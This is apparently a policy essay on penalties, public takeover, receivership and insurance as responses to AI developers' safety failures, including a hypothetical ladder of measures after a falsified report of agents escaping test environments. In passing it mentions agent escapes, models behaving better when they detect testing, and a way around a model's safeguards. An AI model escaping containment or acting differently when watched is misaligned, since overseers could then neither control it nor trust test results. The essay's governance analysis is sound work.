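The European Union's AI Act sets much tougher penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, much as aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and can fine a provider that refuses.

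The table compares these penalties with OpenAI's revenue, which Axios reported in September was close to $70 billion a year. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed the figure.

| Law | What can lead to a penalty | Maximum | Time OpenAI takes to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | About 1 second |
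| SB 53 | A missing document, a false statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act | A breach of the Act's duties, such as a missing report or a false statement | $1 million, then $3 million | 7.5 minutes, then 22.5 minutes |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the rules for general-purpose models, misleading information, or refusal of access or of a requested measure | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 11 days |

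The American fines are too small to outweigh the profit from avoiding even a short delay. Suppose a new model would add 5% to OpenAI's revenue, and a proper risk assessment would delay its release by a week. Skipping the assessment would bring in about $67 million of extra sales. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, it would be more than six times the maximum fine under SB 53. By the H/q rule, a $1 million fine is large enough only for violations that cause no more than $1 million of harm, and only if the state catches all of them.

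The European fine is large enough to matter, but it is based on turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue grew from $30 billion to $70 billion in a year, the maximum would be $900 million, or less than five days of its current revenue. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could act over an attack that came mostly from an unreleased model. However, developers of the most capable models must also address risks that arise during development.

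### The federal government

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationwide, has opened an inquiry into the whole AI industry. Such inquiries can take years, Myrow notes. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company the first time it deceives consumers. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties for each breach. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. An FTC order against OpenAI would therefore do little to punish the July attack, but would make a repeat much more expensive.

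The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. They promised "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. They also agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord has no penalties. The FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but these promises are so general that they would be hard to break. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make them more specific.

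Congress has passed none of the proposed penalties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, and disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict, so California and New York could keep any tougher rules. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three other House members from both parties have published an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

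The harshest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their companion bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would pause work on AI systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal safety review is in place. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). Both bills are in committee.

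Like a bank's capital ratio, a computing limit gives officials a number to check, and training at that scale needs large data centres that are hard to hide. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. The EU presumes that models above the same figure are risky, while SB 53 applies only above 10^26, ten times as much. The pause would stop careful developers as well as careless ones, and a company that learned to train dangerous models with less computing power could stay below the limit.

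The threat of prison would apply personally to the executives who decide whether to train a model, and their company could not serve the sentence for them. It might also make them too cautious, as fear of prosecution did at Railtrack after the Hatfield crash, but that matters less if the purpose is to stop the work altogether. Landes reports another objection, that a pause in one country could let foreign competitors move ahead without making anyone safer.

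Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override him. Some Republicans have introduced their own proposals to slow AI development, but members of Congress had not agreed on the core of a law by early December, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

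## Would takeover work on an AI developer?

While Congress argued about penalties for AI developers, several people proposed that the US government own part or all of these companies. Most of the proposals aim to share the companies' profits, rescue them if investors leave, or make sure the military can use their models. Few respond to a safety failure.

### Who wants public ownership, and why

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) start from the companies' finances, arguing that a new model loses its value within months and that open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want Congress to turn the companies' research arms into something like national laboratories. Local or regional public bodies would run the computing like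 a water utility.

Under this plan, a dangerous developer stays private as long as it makes money. Schneier and Sanders call the companies "too valuable to let die". They oppose a generous payout for investors, but expecting a rescue could still make the companies less careful with money long before any takeover. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, wants lawmakers to rule out a rescue in advance, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*.

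Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would put half of the AI companies in public hands. He says it would share the gains and let the government block decisions that could harm Americans (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sam Altman of OpenAI has reportedly suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Officials and AI executives have discussed voluntary transfers that would pay dividends to households.

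Owning shares in a developer gives the state a reason to avoid regulating it strictly. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and a safety halt would cut its value by 10%. The government would lose $5 billion by ordering the halt if it held a 5% stake, and $50 billion if it held 50%. Japan's government has the same conflict of interest with TEPCO's reactors. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions a golden share, which carries a veto over decisions that threaten public safety. A golden share need not pay dividends, so it avoids this conflict, but officials would have to hear about a dangerous decision in time to veto it.

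In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization on the grounds that AI is dangerous. He compares it to a weapon of mass destruction and says it cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. That is a reason to take over every developer, however careful, so it gives little help in deciding what to do about one company's false report.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts, but does not propose, "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay private while the government demands information, then a say over releases, and then priority access and classified development. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis comes. Four things could speed up the process: a model with widely recognised dangerous abilities, military dependence on the models, a shock from abroad such as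 a Chinese breakthrough, and a training run or release that officials learn about too late, which is the only one of the four that resembles what happened at TEPCO and Chubu.

### The case against public ownership

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects every version of the idea. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, whereas a market lets many companies try different approaches. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. This is a strong objection to Senator Sanders's bill, which would give the state half of every large developer at once. It is weaker against a temporary takeover of one company, because that company's competitors would keep experimenting.

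David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, worries about political control. In June he warned that a central government AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and tie benefits to approved behaviour. In November, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department that refused to approve models until they satisfied officials' concerns about misinformation.

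His prediction about the Democrats is speculation, but the worry behind it applies even to a short takeover. A receiver who controlled a popular model could change what it tells millions of people overnight, a power that no one gains by taking over a reactor. A law could bar the receiver from changing a model's answers except to fix a stated safety fault, and could require the court to publish every change. That would expose crude censorship, though a slight change of emphasis would be hard to prove.

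### What American law allows

The Pentagon came closest to compelling a developer. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth then threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

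Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, writes that the Act certainly lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. It may also let the government make a company accept a contract, or allocate services on conditions that the president sets. Governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it wanted the same product on new terms. A demand to retrain Claude would look like an order for a new product, which the Act does not clearly cover, and Anthropic could also argue that the order violated its freedom of speech. According to an expert cited in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), nobody has used the Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe.

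Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat. Hegseth instead labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts (Mondaq, *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*). In August a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

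The Act is a poor tool for responding to a safety failure because it makes companies produce, and after a false safety report the government would usually want the company to stop. It also gives the president no power to replace a board, and its original power to requisition property expired in 1953. Officials may still find it useful as a threat. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials discussed using it to pressure the board of the chip maker Nvidia.

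A president who seized an AI developer without a statute authorising it would probably lose in court. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Since the threat of a steel shortage in wartime did not justify a seizure without a statute, a falsified test report is unlikely to justify one.

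Even with a statute, the Constitution requires the state to pay "just compensation" for property it takes for public use. This is usually the market value, so a trillion-dollar company would cost about a trillion dollars. If an accident had already cut the company's value to $200 billion, the state would owe roughly that, although the two sides would disagree about the number, as San Francisco and PG&E do over the city's power lines. Halting dangerous work is much cheaper, because the state generally owes nothing for stopping a company from creating a public nuisance.

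A court can also appoint a receiver or a monitor without changing who owns the company. California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which expressly allows a judge to appoint a receiver to stop an unlawful practice. Judges treat receivership as a last resort. In 2005 Thelton Henderson, the judge who later sentenced PG&E, decided to put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver, but only after the state had failed to carry out earlier orders and prisoners were dying needlessly. That receivership lasted well over a decade. A judge in the OpenAI case would almost certainly try an injunction and a monitor first.

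Congress could write a takeover law for AI developers that sets grounds for intervention and provides a trained receiver and funding. The bills under discussion are narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act, from one Democrat and one Republican in the House, would let the homeland security secretary slow, suspend or shut down AI products. Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge those decisions in federal court, Freedom Bunker reports. Both proposals would restrict products but leave the company's managers in charge.

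### What the state would actually get

When a government takes over a nuclear plant, the dangerous material stays on the site. An AI developer's most dangerous asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If a thief or an employee has already copied the weights, seizing the company's copy won't recover the other one. The state would need to lock down access to the weights before announcing the takeover, much as the FDIC closes a bank before its customers hear about it.

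An AI developer's staff would be harder to keep after a takeover than a reactor's. An American reactor operator is licensed for a particular plant, and there may be no other plant within a hundred miles. An AI researcher in San Francisco can move to a competitor nearby, and California law does not enforce agreements that forbid it. OpenAI's board had complete legal authority over the company when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but it could not keep him out. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

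Schneier and Sanders would tie researchers' pay to civil service pay and accept that some would leave. A state laboratory can run existing models with fewer top researchers, but it might struggle to stay at the frontier. The people who leave may also be those who know how the models go wrong. Receivership has an advantage over nationalisation in keeping staff, because it leaves the shares in place and employees' own shares may keep some value.

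Network Rail got the track when it bought Railtrack. But AI developers rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies, so a receiver would take over contracts and very large bills. If a supplier could cancel its contract when a receiver was appointed, the AI service might stop that day. Banking law prevents most of the FDIC's counterparties from cancelling for this reason, and an AI statute would need a similar rule.

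If a developer rents its computing power, the state could also act without a takeover. It could order the cloud company to refuse the developer's large training runs but keep serving the developer's customers. Cloud companies already have some influence. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a possible way around the safeguards of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, before the government restricted access to the model in June.

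That restriction is also the best evidence so far on what happens to customers. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, after what it says was about 90 minutes' warning. Unlike rail passengers, who have no second set of tracks, many of these customers could switch to another developer's model. But switching takes time when an organisation has built a model into its systems. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to stop using Claude.

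### The five questions

A developer can pay for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not for the worst harm that people fear from AI. American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they weigh new rules, so a million deaths would come to $13 trillion, or 13 times the value of a trillion-dollar company. The company's value would also fall as soon as investors heard the news. Even without an accident, Anthropic's shares lost more than 20% by the day after the company went public, Common Dreams reported.

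The need to keep the service running constrains a regulator less with an AI developer than with a power company, because much of the danger comes from work other than serving customers. An unreleased model, for example, was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A regulator can stop new training and hazardous tests while released models keep running. It can't do this with a reactor, because the same chain reaction produces both the electricity and the danger. The separation is imperfect even for AI, since a released model may itself be dangerous and developers retrain released models to fix faults. A long halt would also eventually hurt customers as the released models became outdated.

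Customers can switch to another AI developer more easily than the state can find a new operator for one it takes over. Anthropic and Meta have reported incidents like OpenAI's, so a forced sale to a competitor might put the models under managers with the same weaknesses and leave one fewer company in the market. The government has staff who evaluate models, but running an AI company requires different skills. These difficulties are a reason to change how a developer tests its models before changing its ownership.

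A regulator can check some of an AI developer's claims better than Japan's regulator could check Chubu's. Copies of a model are identical, so outside evaluators can run the same test many times. If a developer claims that its agents escape in fewer than one run in 10,000, about 30,000 runs without an escape would support the claim with 95% confidence. Reactor meltdowns can't be tested this way. But models sometimes behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Repeated tests also don't show how staff responded to a past alert, so the regulator needs logs that the company cannot edit.

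A June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. This access would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

Some of the harm is reversible, because a developer that runs a model on computers it controls can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June. But no order can recall published or stolen weights, so here too the state has to act earlier, on a false report or a near miss.

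### The state's own interests

In its dispute with the government, Anthropic wanted restrictions that the government wanted removed. The appeals court noted that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that the president and the secretary of war, the administration's title for Hegseth, must decide how to balance the risks. If the Pentagon had controlled Anthropic, it could have removed the restrictions without a dispute.

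The two restrictions concerned how the military might use Claude, not the risk of losing control of it. A military owner would also want to keep its model under control, but it would have other reasons to accept risk. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and an agency that depends on a model is likely to oppose switching it off. Secret work is also harder for outsiders to inspect. A takeover law could reduce the problem by making the receiver answer to a court or a civilian safety agency, and by forbidding changes to the developer's limits on military use.

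Foreign competition is a reason to limit any halt to the developer that had the safety failure. Suppose one American developer is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor and one month ahead of the next American one. If a regulator halts the leading developer for three months, its lead over the Chinese company falls to three months, but the country's lead falls only to five because the second American company is now in front. Halting every American developer for three months would cut the country's lead to three months.

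The Cairo Review adds that sudden American interventions make Chinese open-source models more attractive to customers who fear losing access. It also doubts that China would nationalise its own leading developers, because Beijing can already steer them in other ways and a takeover might drive away researchers and slow their work. The fear that a takeover would ruin a laboratory therefore applies even where the government has far more power over companies than it does in America.

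### A ladder for a false safety report

Suppose a developer tells its regulator that agents escaped from a test environment in two of 1,000 runs, but its own logs show 40. No American law sets out what should happen next. The steps below are hypothetical. Like California's six steps for PG&E, they start mildly, but a serious enough trigger can take a company straight to the third step.

| Step | Trigger | What happens |
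|---|---|---|
| 1. Correction order | The safety report contains a materially false statement | Within 20 days the company corrects it, hands over the logs and repeats the test in front of outside evaluators |
| 2. Outside monitor | The company misses the deadline, makes a second false statement, or had a senior manager who knew about the first | The regulator appoints a monitor who reads logs, interviews staff and reports back |
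| 3. Halt to new training | The company misleads the monitor, or the repeated test shows that it cannot contain its agents | Large training runs and hazardous tests stop for 90 days, renewable; released models keep running |
| 4. Receivership | The company breaks the halt, destroys logs or cannot secure its model weights | A court appoints a receiver to run the company; shareholders keep their shares |

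A correction order alone would let a company that lied avoid punishment by telling the truth, so a fine for the false statement should accompany it. The fine should be much smaller if the company confesses before anyone asks, as Kaplow and Shavell proposed. The correction has to come first, because the regulator cannot choose a sensible next step until it knows whether the number is two or 40.

Companies would object to a monitor learning their trade secrets. Employees may be afraid to talk, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. The law could make the monitor liable for leaks and forbid retaliation against anyone who answers the monitor's questions. The regulator should appoint the monitor, since a company that falsified one report has a reason to pick a lenient one. Boeing chose its own consultant under its 2025 agreement.

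A halt costs far more than any American fine for AI developers. If a new model would add 5% to OpenAI's revenue, delaying it by 90 days would lose the company about $860 million in sales. The halt applies only after a company has misled a monitor or failed the repeated test, and it ends when the company can show that its containment works. These limits answer the objection a company might raise, that the loss is out of proportion to one false number. The order should exempt repairs to released models, and a judge should be able to review it within days. A halt can be enforced because large training runs are hard to hide.

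One objection to receivership, also raised about BP, is that a receiver would not know what orders to give. Researchers might also resign, as OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023. But the receiver's first duties would be limited to securing the weights, preserving the logs, keeping the service running and stopping the dangerous tests. Those duties take far fewer people than building the next model, although the people doing them must already know the systems. The state would need a standing team, money for salaries and computing, and a plan that each developer had filed in advance, as large banks do. Without those, the objection would be valid, and the government would do better to renew the halt.

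### Liability and insurance instead

Some legal scholars would rather make AI developers pay for risk than put someone else in control of the companies. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed that developers of advanced AI should pay for the harm it causes even if no one proves they were careless, and should have to carry insurance. He would also let courts award punitive damages after a small accident that could have been a catastrophe.

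Suppose a fault in an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which no company or insurer could cover, and a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident instead. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 million. If courts add $1 billion in punitive damages to the smaller accident, the developer can expect to pay an extra $10 million (1% of $1 billion), which matches the expected harm from the disaster. The developer then has a reason to fix the fault while the company still exists to be sued.

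The billion dollars is 20 times the actual damage. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of more than nine times the damage will rarely satisfy the Constitution, so a judge might cut the award to $450 million or less. Weil's scheme also allows only someone who has suffered a loss to sue. Hugging Face could sue under it, but nobody could sue over a falsified report that had caused no harm.

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, models his proposal for AI on nuclear power in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). American reactor operators must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Trout would make AI developers alone liable for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, up to a limit, and require them to insure against that liability. He expects the insurers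 to study the risks and inspect their customers because their own money is at stake.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the state cover losses too large for any insurer and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate that risk in a survey. If they put the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster at one in 100,000, the fee would be $100 million a year, and a safety measure that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million a year. Unlike damages, the fee is due before any disaster happens, so it gives even a company that could never pay for the disaster a reason to reduce the risk.

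Experts need accurate data to set the right fee. If they believe that agents escaped twice in 1,000 runs when the true figure is 40, they will set it too low. Insurance therefore cannot replace the power to inspect logs, though an insurer can demand access to them as a condition of cover. If the law also barred large training runs without insurance, an insurer that caught a developer lying could stop its training by cancelling the policy, whether or not a minister was willing to act. Developers would then look for the most lenient insurer. American reactor operators have less opportunity to do so, because one pool of insurers provides nearly all of the country's nuclear liability cover.
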